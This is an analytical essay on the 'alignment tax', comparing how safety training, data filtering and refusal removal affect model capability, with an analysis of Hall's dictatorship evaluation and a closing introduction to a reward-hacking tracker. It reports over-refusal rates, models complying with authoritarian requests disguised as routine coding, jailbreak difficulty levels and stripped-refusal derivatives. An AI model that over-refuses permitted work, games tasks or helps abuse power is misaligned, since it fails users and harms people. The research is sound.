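Reasoning training raised accuracy by almost 23 points and the rate of harmful answers by almost 44. DirectRefusal then removed nearly all the harmful answers but lowered accuracy by 31 points, which left the model worse at mathematics and science than the chat model it came from. SafeChain lowered accuracy by only 7 points but removed only about half of the harmful answers. SafeChain's developers had reported that it improved reasoning on some tests, whereas Huang and colleagues found losses on all three of the tests they used.

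The results for the other two models were less consistent. Their capability was tested only on GPQA, where DirectRefusal lowered each model's score by about 15 points. SafeChain lowered a DeepSeek model's score by one point and cut its harmful answers from 50.7% to 42.1%. It lowered the third model, LIMO, by eight points, and LIMO's harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%. Huang and colleagues describe a trade-off between reasoning and safety, but LIMO lost reasoning ability without becoming safer, which looks more like damage from a badly matched dataset.

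DirectRefusal is also a very crude form of safety training. It contains no harmless questions, so a model never practises telling them from harmful ones, and it trains a model whose skill depends on long thinking to think as briefly as possible. Training took ten minutes on eight chips. The reasoning ability may also have been fragile, since s1.1 had acquired it from a small set of worked examples rather than from long reinforcement learning. It isn't very surprising that a thousand examples of brief refusals could weaken an ability learned the same way.

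"Harmful" covers some mild material here. One test question asks for the Spanish equivalent of the f-word. The reasoning model worked it out after several hundred words of deliberation, and the judging program marked the answer as offensive. After SafeChain, the model still listed Spanish swear words but wrongly told the user that none of them fitted, so its answer was less accurate and no more polite.

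### Rewriting the safety data

Xie and colleagues suspected that much of the damage came from the wording of the safety examples. Other models or people had written them, so a model training on them had to learn an unfamiliar style along with the refusals. Their method, distribution-grounded refinement, rewrites the examples first:

1. The model that is about to receive the training restates each piece of safety reasoning in its own words, and then does the same with each answer.
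2. A filter discards any rewrite that rambles past 5,000 tokens, or in which the model comments on the rewriting task instead of doing it. The original text takes the place of a discarded rewrite.
3. Ordinary supervised training follows, with the same settings as before.

The experiment used s1.1-7B, a smaller relative of the model in *Safety Tax*, and averaged its scores on four reasoning tests and three safety tests. Before any safety training, the model scored 57.8% on reasoning and 38.3% on safety. After plain training on DirectRefusal, it scored 18.5% and 99.5%. It lost 39.3 points of reasoning accuracy and gained 61.2 points of safety, or 0.64 points lost per point gained. With the rewritten data, it scored 48.7% and 96.3%. That is a loss of 9.1 points for a gain of 58.0, or 0.16 points lost per point gained, a quarter of the ratio under plain training.

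The same sum for their other experiments gives:

| Model and safety data | Accuracy lost per point of safety, plain data | Accuracy lost per point of safety, rewritten data |
|---|---|---|
| 7B, DirectRefusal | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| 7B, R1-ACT | 0.61 | 0.26 |
| 7B, STAR-1 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| 32B, DirectRefusal | 0.31 | 0.13 |

Both versions of the data train the model to refuse these requests, and only the wording differs. So the refusals can't explain most of the capability lost in plain training on DirectRefusal. This is probably the most informative result in this literature, because *Safety Tax* made no such comparison. A thousand harmless examples in an equally unfamiliar style might have done similar damage, in which case "safety tax" would be the wrong name for it. Rewriting helped much less with STAR-1, whose examples contain longer and more careful reasoning, and some loss remained in every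 case.

The rewritten data also gave slightly weaker protection. On WildJailbreak, a set of prompts designed to trick models into misbehaving, the 7B model's safety score was 91.2% with rewritten DirectRefusal and 98.8% with the plain version. At 32B the gap was wider, 82.0% against 91.6%. A developer concerned mostly with determined attackers might prefer the plain version.

The crude method, plain DirectRefusal, reduced the larger model's scores less. On the three reasoning tests given to both models, the 7B model lost an average of 47 points and the 32B model lost 26. With rewritten data, each lost about 9 points. This partly agrees with the finding of Bai and colleagues that alignment reduces capability less in large models, though most of the larger model's advantage disappeared with the better data.

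Xie and colleagues also varied the amount of safety data. Ten DirectRefusal examples raised the safety score from 38.3% to 89.3%, more than four fifths of the gain from a thousand. As the number of plain examples rose from 100 to 600, reasoning accuracy fell from 56.6% to 16.4%. Most of the safety gain therefore comes from the first few examples, while reasoning keeps getting worse as more are added. In a second series, they kept the total at 600 and rewrote a rising share of the examples, and accuracy climbed from 29.0% to 66.4%. The end of the first series and the start of the second both seem to use 600 plain examples, yet their accuracies differ by more than twelve points, so single training runs of this kind evidently vary a good deal.

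Safety training also made the model refuse harmless requests. Xie and colleagues tested this with XSTest, a set of prompts that includes harmless questions with alarming wording. The original model refused none of the harmless questions, but after DirectRefusal training it refused about half, whether it had seen a thousand examples or ten. A model trained on the full R1-ACT set refused 19%, fewer because that set includes harmless requests as well as harmful ones. A model trained on ten R1-ACT examples that all happened to be harmful refused 56%. Refusals could therefore also account for some of the apparent loss of reasoning in these experiments.

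In one of their side experiments, safety training did not reduce reasoning ability. They used QLoRA, which saves computing resources by training a small set of added weights instead of all the model's weights. With rewritten data, safety rose to 98.7% and reasoning to 59.2%, slightly above where it started. But the plain data had no effect in the same set-up, leaving safety scores on all three tests identical to those from before the training. That is hard to explain, because ten examples of the plain data are enough to have an effect elsewhere, so the experiment needs repeating.

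### Training only where it does no harm

Another approach leaves the safety data unchanged but restricts how training on it can change the model's weights. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (Niu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, develops a strict version of this.

Each layer of a language model multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the results. If a layer had only two inputs, and the second was always zero when the model worked on mathematics, code or everyday questions, changing the weight on the second input wouldn't affect that work. It could still change the layer's output on a dangerous request, if the second input isn't zero there. The "null space" is the set of these harmless changes. If the columns of a matrix K are the inputs that a layer receives during general tasks,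 a change Δ to the layer's weights W is harmless when ΔK = 0, because then (W + Δ)K = WK and the layer's outputs on those tasks stay the same.

Niu and colleagues found these directions in a real model by running 1,000 general questions through it, recording the inputs to each layer, and identifying the directions in which those inputs stayed close to zero. During reinforcement learning on harmful requests, they kept only the part of each weight change that lay in these directions. This is stricter than removing only the part that conflicts with general skills, because it also removes changes that would have improved those skills.

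The researchers compared their method, NSPO, with several others on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The first two columns of results give the percentage of harmful requests that got harmful answers, so lower is better. The last three give accuracy in mathematics.

| Method | HarmBench | SORRY-Bench | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 13.8 | 41.9 | 81.7 | 74.8 | 37.8 |
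| W-DOOR | 0.5 | 15.0 | 57.9 | 37.2 | 15.2 |
| BFPO | 11.3 | 34.3 | 83.9 | 74.6 | 36.4 |
| NSPO | 0.5 | 19.5 | 82.0 | 75.1 | 39.0 |

W-DOOR and NSPO made the model equally safe on HarmBench, but W-DOOR halved its MATH score while NSPO left it unchanged. BFPO also preserved the MATH score but improved safety much less. On a Llama model with 8 billion weights, NSPO reduced harmful answers on HarmBench from 7.5% to 0.2% and lowered the MATH score by less than half a point. That model's largest loss was about three points, on a test of following instructions.

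W-DOOR lost 38 points on MATH with Qwen but only about seven with Llama, so the Qwen comparison probably overstates NSPO's advantage. None of the fourteen tests in the main comparison measures over-refusal, and the program that supplied the reward during training checked only whether a response was safe, so the model could have satisfied it by refusing everything. The model clearly didn't do that, since it still followed ordinary instructions well, but it could have become much more likely to refuse borderline questions without any of these tests detecting the change.

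Forgetting depends more on the direction of a weight change than on its size. Niu and colleagues found that the usual penalty for straying from old behaviour protected general skills but made the safety training much weaker. NSPO dropped the penalty, and the weights moved further than they did under ordinary training, but the model's internal representations of general questions shifted less than they did without any restraint.

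When Niu and colleagues used 2,000 general questions instead of 500 to decide what to protect, general skills held up better but safety got worse. The more directions the method reserves for existing skills, the fewer remain for safety, which is the kind of entanglement that Young's tax rate is meant to measure. In these two models, enough directions evidently remained for refusals, but nobody would know in advance whether enough would remain for something subtler, such as honesty about failed work.

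### Training safety and reasoning together

*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combined several of these ideas and applied them to reasoning models of very different sizes. The method starts with a warm-up on 100 safety prompts, then selects training problems that are moderately difficult for the particular model, because a model learns nothing from problems it always solves. The main stage uses reinforcement learning to train the model on safety and reasoning together.

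A single score for "safe" would be easy to satisfy by refusing, so another model marks each response to a harmful request on four points:

- whether the reasoning assesses the danger explicitly;
- whether the reasoning and the answer are both free of harmful content;
- whether the two agree with each other;
- whether the answer offers something useful, such as a safe alternative.

When a safety step would harm reasoning, the method adds just enough of the reasoning direction to cancel the harm, as in the earlier example of a model with two weights. Otherwise it leaves the step unchanged. Unlike NSPO, this method allows safety training to improve reasoning when the same step helps both.

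Sun and colleagues prove that, to a first approximation, the corrected steps do no harm, and that a sum of squared step sizes limits any remaining loss. Halving every step cuts each term to a quarter, but training would then take about twice as many steps, so the limit on the total falls by about half. However, to preserve as much of the safety signal as possible, the method calculates the reasoning direction from the problems that conflict with safety least, so the problems most at risk are the most likely to be left out of that calculation.

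The reported losses are very small. On a 7-billion-weight model, average safety rose from 44.0% to 92.8%, while average capability fell from 65.5% to 64.8%. By the measure used for the rewritten data, that is a loss of 0.01 points of capability per point of safety gained. Models with 1.5 and 14 billion weights became slightly more capable on average. The 7B average includes a six-point fall on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, and small gains on three other tests made up for less than half of that fall.

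Plain reinforcement learning did fairly well in the same comparison. Two standard methods with a single safety score lowered the 7B model's capability by three to four points, though they also improved safety less. When the researchers removed the correction for conflicting steps from their own method, the model lost about two and a half points on MATH500 and one on LiveCodeBench. The correction helps, but the loss it prevents is far smaller than the 31-point loss in *Safety Tax*. Huang and colleagues had noted that their results came from supervised training and might not carry over to reinforcement learning, and this comparison supports their caution.

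Over-refusal is the weak point. The safety scores that the paper features for its 7B model match those of a version that wrongly refused 47.7% of harmless test prompts, up from 4.7% for the original model. Adding harmless but suspicious-looking prompts to the training reduced this to 22.3%, still nearly five times the original rate, and lowered safety by about three points. Users would certainly experience these refusals as a loss that mathematics tests don't measure.

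### From small models to frontier training

Almost all the models in the 2025 and 2026 experiments were open models with between 1.5 and 32 billion weights. The main exception is in *SAVeR²*, where Sun and colleagues also trained DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion, on 1,024 chips. The model's rate of safe answers rose from 94.6% to 98.8%, and its score for the safety of its reasoning rose from 38.0% to 73.0%. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 86.6% to 85.3%. This small loss is encouraging, but MMLU was the only capability test in that comparison, and reasoning models have lost more on other tests. In *Safety Tax* and the rewriting experiments, plain safety data lowered scores most on mathematics tests such as MATH500.

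The order of training may matter more than size. In these experiments, researchers add safety training to a finished model, often using examples of a single kind. The largest developers don't appear to work this way. DeepSeek's report on R1, which Huang and colleagues quote, describes a late stage of reinforcement learning for helpfulness and harmlessness "while simultaneously refining its reasoning capabilities". OpenAI attributes Astra's alignment to changes in nearly every stage of training. A company that trains this way can add more mathematics if the model's mathematics score drops, whereas an experiment like *Safety Tax* reports the drop without trying to correct it.

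For that reason, the large losses in these papers are a poor guide to what a frontier model gives up. They show how much capability careless safety training can destroy, but later methods avoid most of that loss, at least for refusals. Frontier developers also want honest reports and restraint with powerful tools, and none of these experiments measured how training for these affects capability. Even the companies would find this difficult to measure, because when safety training runs through the whole process, there is no finished but unaligned model to test beforehand. The nearest substitutes are the helpful-only versions that some companies keep.

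## Experiments: withholding dangerous knowledge or leaving refusals out

A helpful-only model attempts whatever its user asks, but it can use only what it learned in training. If the developer kept virology papers out of the training text, the helpful-only version will be as weak in virology as the released one, so comparing the two won't reveal the loss. Researchers therefore need two kinds of experiment to measure how much capability restrictions remove. One compares models trained with and without the dangerous material, and the other compares a model that refuses requests with a version that doesn't.

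Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish suppressing an ability from removing it. A suppressed ability remains in the weights, but the model has learned not to use it. Refusal training and preference training mostly suppress abilities. Removal means the weights no longer contain the ability, and the most direct way to achieve this is to leave the relevant text out of training. *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post by the open-source research group EleutherAI, gives the example that a model with no knowledge of bomb-making is unlikely to help anyone make a bomb, even if it never refuses.

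Siddiqui and colleagues call both approaches "capability control", meaning hard limits on what a system may do in any context, and want developers to treat it as a separate goal from alignment. Alignment depends on context, since a question may be fine in a classroom and alarming elsewhere. A capability limit would rule out detailed help with making a pathogen deadlier, no matter who asks or why.

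They also conjecture that capability control causes most of the alignment tax, and cite over-refusal as support. But that can't be the whole explanation, because InstructGPT got worse at reading and translation tests even though it had no refusal training, and much of the damage from one set of safety examples disappeared when researchers changed only the wording. The conjecture also groups refusing requests with withholding knowledge, which could reduce capability by very different amounts.

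### Leaving out dangerous biology

In *Deep Ignorance*, the paper behind the EleutherAI post, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. One learned from all the available text, and the others from text filtered to remove dangerous biology. The filter flagged documents containing at least two terms from a blocklist. The strict version dropped every flagged document, about 8% of the main training text. A milder version used a small classifier to recheck the flagged documents in the text for the last phase of training, and restored roughly half of them. The classifier needed less than 1% of the computing power used in training. Every model trained on 550 billion tokens, so the filtered models saw as much text as the unfiltered one.

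The models' knowledge was hard to measure because answers on the usual test, WMDP-Bio, can often be guessed. The test has four-option questions on biology related to weapons, and always picking the longest option scores 46%. The unfiltered model scored only about 50%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed the questions that other models could guess from the options alone. They also made a version that doesn't show the options and measured the probability the model assigned to each answer. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version. They also did worse than the unfiltered model on the multiple-choice questions, but by a smaller margin.

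To measure other abilities, the team used tests of reading and everyday reasoning, along with 53 of the 57 subjects in MMLU, leaving out the four closest to the filtered material. They found no net loss. But these models were weak by current standards, and a test of general knowledge at this level wouldn't show whether filtering had damaged more advanced abilities, such as helping to design a vaccine trial.

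When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models answered well. They had lost facts but could still read and reason about the subject. This weakens the filter as a safeguard, because a search tool can supply the missing facts. The loss is also reversible, and the team suggests that a company running a closed model could give only trusted users access to a database of the withheld knowledge.

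The team also tried teaching the models false biology. This worked no better than leaving the biology out, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on the dangerous questions. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that even wrong biology made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

### How far the damage spreads

When developers withhold dangerous biology from a model, it may also lose ordinary biology that virologists need for harmless work. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) studied how much is lost by trying to remove medicine while keeping biology. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because their models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, were too small to have dangerous abilities.

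Rathi and Radford filtered single tokens instead of whole documents. If an article about hydroponic farming contains one sentence on salmonella, a document filter must either keep that sentence or discard the whole article. Their filter hid only the medical words and left the rest in place. In a direct comparison, it reduced the model's ability in biology less than document filtering did, for the same reduction in medical ability.

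The largest filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams. They did slightly worse than unfiltered models in biology and no worse in other subjects, including other sciences. Their answers to health questions were often nonsense, and one described bone cysts as "a type of bacteria".

Rathi and Radford also expressed the loss in terms of training compute. Their largest token-filtered model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. With document filtering, the figure was about one thirtieth. Both gaps widened as the models grew. Up to 1.8 billion weights, larger models did not work out the missing medicine from the remaining text. It is unknown whether this would hold for models a thousand times larger.

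Removing knowledge from a model can also make it easier to train the model to refuse. Rathi and Radford trained their models to decline health questions and answer ordinary ones. The model that had never seen the medical words declined health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, and it didn't noticeably decline more ordinary requests. They attribute this to the model only having to tell familiar text from unfamiliar text, which is easy. But the model trained with document filtering declined ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. The filtered models were also worse at telling neurology from infectious disease, so a developer would have trouble permitting one and forbidding the other.

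Anthropic's own experiment had a smaller effect. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports that removing text on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons reduced harmful capability by 33% relative to chance. Raw accuracy fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. If guessing scores 25%, the model's margin above chance shrank by a third, from 8.7 points to 5.8. The model therefore knew little about the subject even before filtering. Its scores for general knowledge, code and prose held up, as one would expect after such a small change.

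OpenAI reports filtering the pretraining text of an open-weight model for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). Stella Biderman, one of the researchers on *Deep Ignorance*, told the magazine that AI companies reveal almost nothing about how they filter their data. An outsider who finds a commercial model weak in virology can't easily tell whether the developer removed the knowledge, the model never learned it well, or the model is withholding what it knows.

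A different training method could make such comparisons easier. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes setting aside some of a model's weights for the unwanted subject. Training on dangerous examples changes only those weights, while the model trains on ordinary examples with them switched off. After training, the developer sets them to zero. In principle, a single training run would then produce two versions of the model, one with the dangerous knowledge and one without.

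### Hacking is mostly programming

In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI did something similar at a much larger scale, with Kimi K3.1 Pro, a new open-weight model of nearly 3 trillion weights. During training, the company noticed that the model was getting steadily better at breaking into software. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that Moonshot traced this to security material in the general text used midway through training and in the tasks used for reinforcement learning. The company removed the material from both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

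It then tested the result on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model had three attempts at each task and succeeded if it could make the target run code of its choosing. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives these scores:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained with the security material | 90.5% |
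| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |

Removing the security material doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but this erased less than ten of the 57 points K3.1 Pro had gained over K3. The other 48 points came from training that Moonshot's filter did not identify as related to security.

Maier writes that nobody had trained the model to hack on purpose. This is slightly overstated, because the reinforcement learning included security tasks, but the scores support the broader point. Finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skill as debugging it, and a developer can't remove debugging from a programming assistant. Siddiqui and colleagues discuss a similar objection, that knowledge in a large model is too interconnected to remove the dangerous part without harming general reasoning. The experiments with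 biology and medicine mostly contradict this objection, but the Kimi result partly supports it. This may be because the biology tests require particular facts found in particular documents, while writing an exploit requires skills that a model can learn from almost any code.

According to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), Moonshot only wanted to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". By its own test, it narrowly succeeded. The released version falls a few points short of DeepSeek's open model, which the version with the security material would have beaten.

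The released model is still very good at hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute tested it on simulated computer networks and published the results on December 8 as *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). On three new networks, the model did about as well as Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June. Neither model completed the institute's hardest network.

Cutting the security material did not make ordinary programming ability collapse, but it may have lowered scores by a few points. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4% and well ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 58.2%. On Moonshot's own test of long programming projects, the model scored 61.2%, up from 55.95% for K3. These results can't rule out a small loss because they cover only the released model, and K3.1 Pro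 also had far more reinforcement learning than K3. Measuring any loss would require running the version with the security material on the same programming tests.

### What refusals hide

For refusals, the equivalent comparison is between a helpful-only version of a model and the released one. Suppose both take an exam of 100 virology questions. The helpful-only version answers everything and gets 90 right. The released version declines 40 questions and gets 54 of the other 60 right. The scores are 90% and 54%, but both versions are right on 90% of the questions they answer, so refusals account for the whole gap. If the released version had got only 42 of its 60 right, it might have lost knowledge as well, or it might have declined the easy questions and attempted the hard ones. Scoring the helpful-only version on the same 60 questions would help show which.

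There is little direct evidence on how much refusal training alone reduces a frontier model's capability. Developers mostly use helpful-only versions in risk tests, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, because a refusal there could make a dangerous model look harmless. Those tests cover subjects like weapons and hacking, so they provide little evidence about whether training a model to refuse makes it worse at drafting a contract. Even in biology, a helpful-only score alone can't show whether refusal training reduced a model's ability or only made it decline to answer. OpenAI did test GPT-4 on exams in ordinary subjects, and its scores barely differed before and after preference training, but that comparison measures the effect of preference training as a whole.

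Government testers also try to keep refusals out of their measurements. In 2026, the UK institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested Kimi K3 against leading US models. According to NIST, the US standards agency, they switched off the US models' external safeguards "to reduce refusals" and measure the most those models could do. The public versions have these safeguards on, so ordinary customers would get less help with hacking than the testers did.

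Kimi K3 needed no such adjustment. The Decoder reports that its safeguards didn't block exploit development, and that it still trailed the leading US models by a wide margin. Its low score must reflect a lack of ability, because it wasn't refusing to help. With their safeguards on, the US models could have scored just as badly because they refused, and someone comparing only the public versions' scores couldn't have told the two cases apart.

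### Uncensored derivatives

If refusals hide a lot of general ability, removing them should reveal it. Third parties have already removed refusals from many open-weight models. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) found 8,608 entries for such models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Sokhansanj tested a selection of them, and they complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests on average, compared with 18.8% for unmodified models.

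That is a very large change in willingness, but it doesn't measure ability, because a model can agree to help and then give a wrong answer. Some altered models with 14 billion weights complied at least as often as ones with 70 billion, but this doesn't show that the smaller models were equally capable.

Sokhansanj cites two earlier studies in which researchers removed most of a model's refusals. In both, scores on general tasks and benchmarks did not fall substantially, though Sokhansanj also mentions that performance sometimes degrades. The two studies are good evidence that removing refusals can leave general ability mostly intact. They don't support the idea that alignment was hiding a much stronger model, since scores would then have clearly risen.

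Small differences between a derivative and its original are hard to interpret. More than half of the models Sokhansanj identified come in a format designed for home computers, and many are compressed by storing each weight at much lower precision, which saves memory but can reduce accuracy. If a compressed derivative scores two points below its uncompressed original, the compression may have caused the drop, so a fair test would run both at the same precision. Some derivatives are also blends of several models, so a higher score could come from another model in the blend.

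Uncensored derivatives also can't show how much ability safety training destroyed. Suppose safety training lowered a model's mathematics score from 60 to 55 by overwriting something useful. An uncensored derivative would probably still score about 55, because the model wasn't refusing the mathematics questions, and making it more compliant doesn't restore lost ability. The unchanged score would be evidence against hidden ability, but measuring the loss requires testing the model before and after safety training, or comparing it with a helpful-only version trained separately.

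### Why the average hardly moves

These experiments suggest that most of the loss is confined to the restricted subject, with some spillover into related ones. The evidence is strongest for withheld knowledge, where researchers trained matched models and looked for damage elsewhere, although all the models with published side-by-side general scores were small or only lightly affected. The evidence is weaker for refusals. The general losses in the previous section came mostly from crude training methods, and nothing in the work on derivatives suggests that refusals hold back much general ability.

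Benchmark averages barely show a loss confined to one subject. MMLU, for example, covers 57 subjects. If a developer removed enough text to lower a model's virology score from 60% to 25%, the level of random guessing, and nothing else changed, an average that weights every subject equally would fall by 0.6 points, which is easy to mistake for noise. Two models can therefore look equally capable in a launch announcement even though one is nearly useless to a virologist, and lawyers and accountants using that model would have no reason to notice.

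## Comparing released models: does the correlation hold?

Whether the strongest models on sale are also the most heavily aligned depends on what each company decided to build, so experiments on a single model can't settle it. That requires giving many companies' models the same tests and comparing the results with a measure of ability. Four public comparisons in 2026 made this partly possible. They cover willingness to help a would-be dictator, cheating on ordinary work, refusal of harmful requests, and the cost of getting past a company's safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic did best on cheating and safeguards and were among the strictest about helping dictators, but this could be because their models are capable or because of other things about the two companies.

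### Helping a dictator

In March 2026, for *The Dictatorship Eval*, the political scientist Andy Hall tested whether five models would help someone seize or abuse political power: Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4 and DeepSeek V3.2. The 138 scenarios drew on tactics used by past authoritarians and included building a surveillance system, seeding disinformation and rigging an AI model to hide safety problems from inspectors. Other language models marked each answer out of 5, in rotation so that none marked its own work. A mark of 4 or 5 counted as resistance, meaning the model had refused or meaningfully resisted the harmful part.

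Hall made the requests at six levels of difficulty, the easiest of which was simply asking. Claude and GPT-5.4 resisted all the direct requests and Gemini resisted most, while Grok complied with about half and DeepSeek with nearly 80%. Harder versions used euphemisms, spread the request over several turns or put it in a document. Claude and GPT-5.4 still resisted every multi-turn request, while DeepSeek complied with all of them.

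At the hardest level, Hall asked for an innocent-looking change to a program whose code made its authoritarian purpose plain. All five models complied almost every time. GPT-5.4 fixed a bug in a social credit database, and Opus 4.6 added logging to a system designed to give worse answers to a company's critics. The large gap between strict and permissive models on requests that looked political nearly disappeared when the request looked like routine programming.

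Hall had not yet compared the judges' marks with human ratings. A bigger limitation is that the test contained no harmless requests, so a model that refused to discuss politics at all would have got a perfect score. Hall acknowledges that a request to streamline content moderation could be ordinary administration or a tool of repression, depending on context the model can't see.

By July, Hall's leaderboard covered 20 models, with 103 held-out scenarios at nine levels of difficulty. A blog post, Live in the Future's *The Alignment Tax*, collected the scores on July 20. Claude Fable 5 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 tied for first with 91.3% resistance (94 of 103 scenarios). Llama 4 Maverick, an older open-weight model also from Meta, finished last with 0%.

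The March and July figures don't form a single series. In March, Opus 4.6 complied with nearly all the requests to edit code, but in July it resisted 71.4% of the scenarios in which harm built up over several coding requests. The model may have had more chances to detect the harm in those scenarios.

### A rank correlation

Live in the Future compared each model's resistance with its score on SWE-bench Verified to see whether stronger models resisted more. This benchmark consists of 500 real problems from open-source software projects, and a model solves one if its fix passes the project's own tests.

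For ten of the 20 models, the blog had no published score and made an estimate from related models. Some of the estimates are implausible. Qwen 3.6 Plus has a published score of 78.8%, yet the blog puts its successor, Qwen 3.7 Plus, at about 57%. The estimates also include all the lowest scores in the table, so they produce much of the contrast between weak, compliant models and strong, resistant ones. An eleventh model, Kimi K3, appears with the score of an earlier version, K2.6. Leaving out these eleven gives nine models with both figures:

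| Model | Resistance | Rank | SWE-bench Verified | Rank | Gap between ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.3% | 1 | 95.0% | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 88.3% | 2 | 87.6% | 3 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 86.4% | 3 | 88.6% | 2 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 85.4% | 4 | 82.2% | 4 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.5% | 5 | 80.8% | 5 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53.4% | 6 | 80.6% | 6.5 | 0.5 |
| GLM 5.2 | 46.6% | 7 | 80.0% | 8 | 1 |
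| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 38.8% | 8 | 78.8% | 9 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 11.7% | 9 | 80.6% | 6.5 | 2.5 |

The blog took most of these SWE-bench scores from developers' announcements and public score trackers. Another AI company, Thinking Machines, measured Sol and GLM 5.2. Because the scores come from different testers, small differences between them may not mean much.

Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely two orderings agree. It is 1 if they match exactly, −1 if one reverses the other and around 0 if they are unrelated. With n models and a gap of d between each model's two ranks, the formula is:

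ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

The squared gaps add up to 10.5, so ρ = 1 − 63/720, or 0.91. Correcting for the tie between Gemini and DeepSeek still gives 0.91. On these figures, the models that fixed more software also strongly tended to resist more authoritarian requests.

But four of the nine models come from Anthropic, and they take four of the top five places in both rankings. They share a training approach and a written constitution, so counting them separately treats one company's policy as four pieces of evidence. With one model per developer, the correlation falls to 0.75, whichever Claude model is used. Without Anthropic, it falls to 0.56. With five models and one tie, a correlation at least that high would occur by chance about 18% of the time (in 11 of the 60 possible orderings).

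Removing Anthropic's models also removes most of the variation in ability. The five remaining models score between 78.8% and 82.2% on SWE-bench, a difference of 17 problems out of 500, while their resistance ranges from 11.7% to 85.4%. When models are this close in ability, a few problems can change their ranking. The correlation among the five would be 1 if DeepSeek V4 Pro had solved ten fewer problems, and 0 if it had solved ten more. The same changes would move the nine-model correlation only between 0.98 and 0.73, though much of that stability comes from Anthropic's models.

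The choice of ability test also matters. The blog gives published scores on GPQA, the graduate-level science test, for only four of the models: Gemini 3.1 Pro (94.3%), Opus 4.8 (93.6%), Fable 5 (91.3%) and GLM 5.2 (91.2%). The rank correlation between these scores and resistance is only 0.2, so measuring ability by science instead of programming would have given little reason to claim a pattern. However, four models are far too few to draw a conclusion from, and Fable's GPQA score is identical to its resistance score, which might be a copying error.

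The July data do support the narrower claim that no model had yet combined the highest programming scores with low resistance. All four models that scored above 82% on SWE-bench resisted at least 85% of the scenarios. Those four came from two companies. Among models that scored around 80%, resistance varied widely.

### Does Claude refuse 91% of requests?

Live in the Future draws a much stronger conclusion. It calls Fable 5 the smartest model in the comparison, says the model "refuses 91% of requests", and concludes that the market offers models that are "smart but paralyzed" or "dumb but helpful".

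The blog's reading of the test is wrong. All 103 scenarios ask for help with an abuse of power, so the 91% is the share of harmful requests that the model refused. The blog's own table rules out its reading, since a model that refused 91% of all requests could not have solved 95% of the problems on SWE-bench.

The blog also claims that Claude would refuse to help someone analyse a voter dataset because the words resemble voter suppression. That may happen sometimes, and over-refusal is a real problem, as the safety-training experiments showed, but Hall's test can't detect it. Measuring over-refusal would take matched pairs of requests, such as one to parse voter records for a registration drive and another to find voters to strike off the rolls. The better model would treat the two differently.

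The blog's results for Llama 4 Maverick contradict each other. It reports that Llama resisted 0% of the scenarios and "refuses nothing", but also that Llama "refuses direct requests perfectly" and that 18 of the 20 models, all but two DeepSeek models, resisted every direct request. If the 103 scenarios include even one direct request, Llama's total can't be zero. Either one of the figures is wrong or the total leaves out direct requests, the easiest level, and the blog doesn't explain which.

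The contradiction matters because the blog bases an argument on those direct requests. Capable models might resist more because they better understand what a request is for. The blog rejects this explanation because Llama and Fable 5 did equally well on the easiest level, where it argues real understanding should also have made a difference. But a test that nearly every model passes can't show which models understand more.

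Differences in understanding should show up on the harder levels, and large gaps did appear there. When the harm was hidden in a data file, Fable 5 resisted all 21 scenarios, Opus 4.8 resisted 12 of 24, GLM 5.2 resisted 3 of 24 and Llama resisted none. These results fit the idea that stronger models notice more, but they fit equally well with Anthropic having trained Fable harder on this kind of request. On the harmful coding projects, the older Opus 4.7 slightly outscored Fable, by 95.2% to 91.7%, which suggests that ability isn't the only factor. As the blog acknowledges, the companies with the most capable models also invest the most in safety training, so totals alone can't separate the effects of capability and training.

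### Cheating at ordinary work

Hall's test measures whether a model refuses a bad request. Models can also misbehave when the request is innocent, which matters to customers. On December 1, the AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often models working as agents cheat to finish ordinary tasks, a behavior known as reward hacking. It covers 20 models and 25 scenarios.

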